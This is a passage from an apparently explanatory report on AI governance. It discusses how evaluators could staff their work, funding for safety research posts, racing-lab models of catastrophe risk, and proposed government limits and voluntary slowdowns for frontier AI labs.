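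A researcher on loan to an evaluator has a conflict of interest when examining their own employer. If they examine a competitor instead, they may learn its secrets and take them back to their employer, which is the spread of know-how that a truce is meant to prevent. Evaluators could avoid both problems by having borrowed staff build the tests and permanent staff run the examinations.

#### Funding for safety posts

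A funder with $100 million a year could pay for 200 safety posts at $500,000 each, a third as many as the 600 full-time technical researchers McAleese counted. But if experienced people are scarce, much of the money would go to higher pay for people already in the field, as Goolsbee found for government research. The funder would get more new research by spending part of the money on training programmes such as MATS and on computing power.

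More safety work would not necessarily slow the race. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the racing labs also raise their capabilities share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 percent, but the faster capabilities work offsets some of the benefit.

#### Limits on speed itself

The AI Futures Project proposes four kinds of government limit on American labs:

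- A temporary ban on making frontier models more capable.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results.
- A rule that labs may use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate for each company.

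The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of computing power for capabilities research, a tenth of what Gan's racing labs use. By Gan's formula, the takeoff period would then last about 33 months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power, in which case the period would last about 28 months. Either delay is far longer than the 18-day delay from a 10 percent cut in research input.

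Fixed shares would add most of their extra time early in the takeoff period, when the danger is lower, whereas the rule about older models would slow the later stages more. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk, because it would reward a company for safer designs as well as for going slowly. But a cap requires assessors who can quantify the risk of catastrophe and resist pressure from the companies, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked.

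A lab can also slow down without a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic. UChicago Harris describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which competitors respond to a credible promise to slow down by slowing down too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer, and that investors are betting on speed. Gan's results fall between the two. When one of three labs cuts its research to the jointly chosen level, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.
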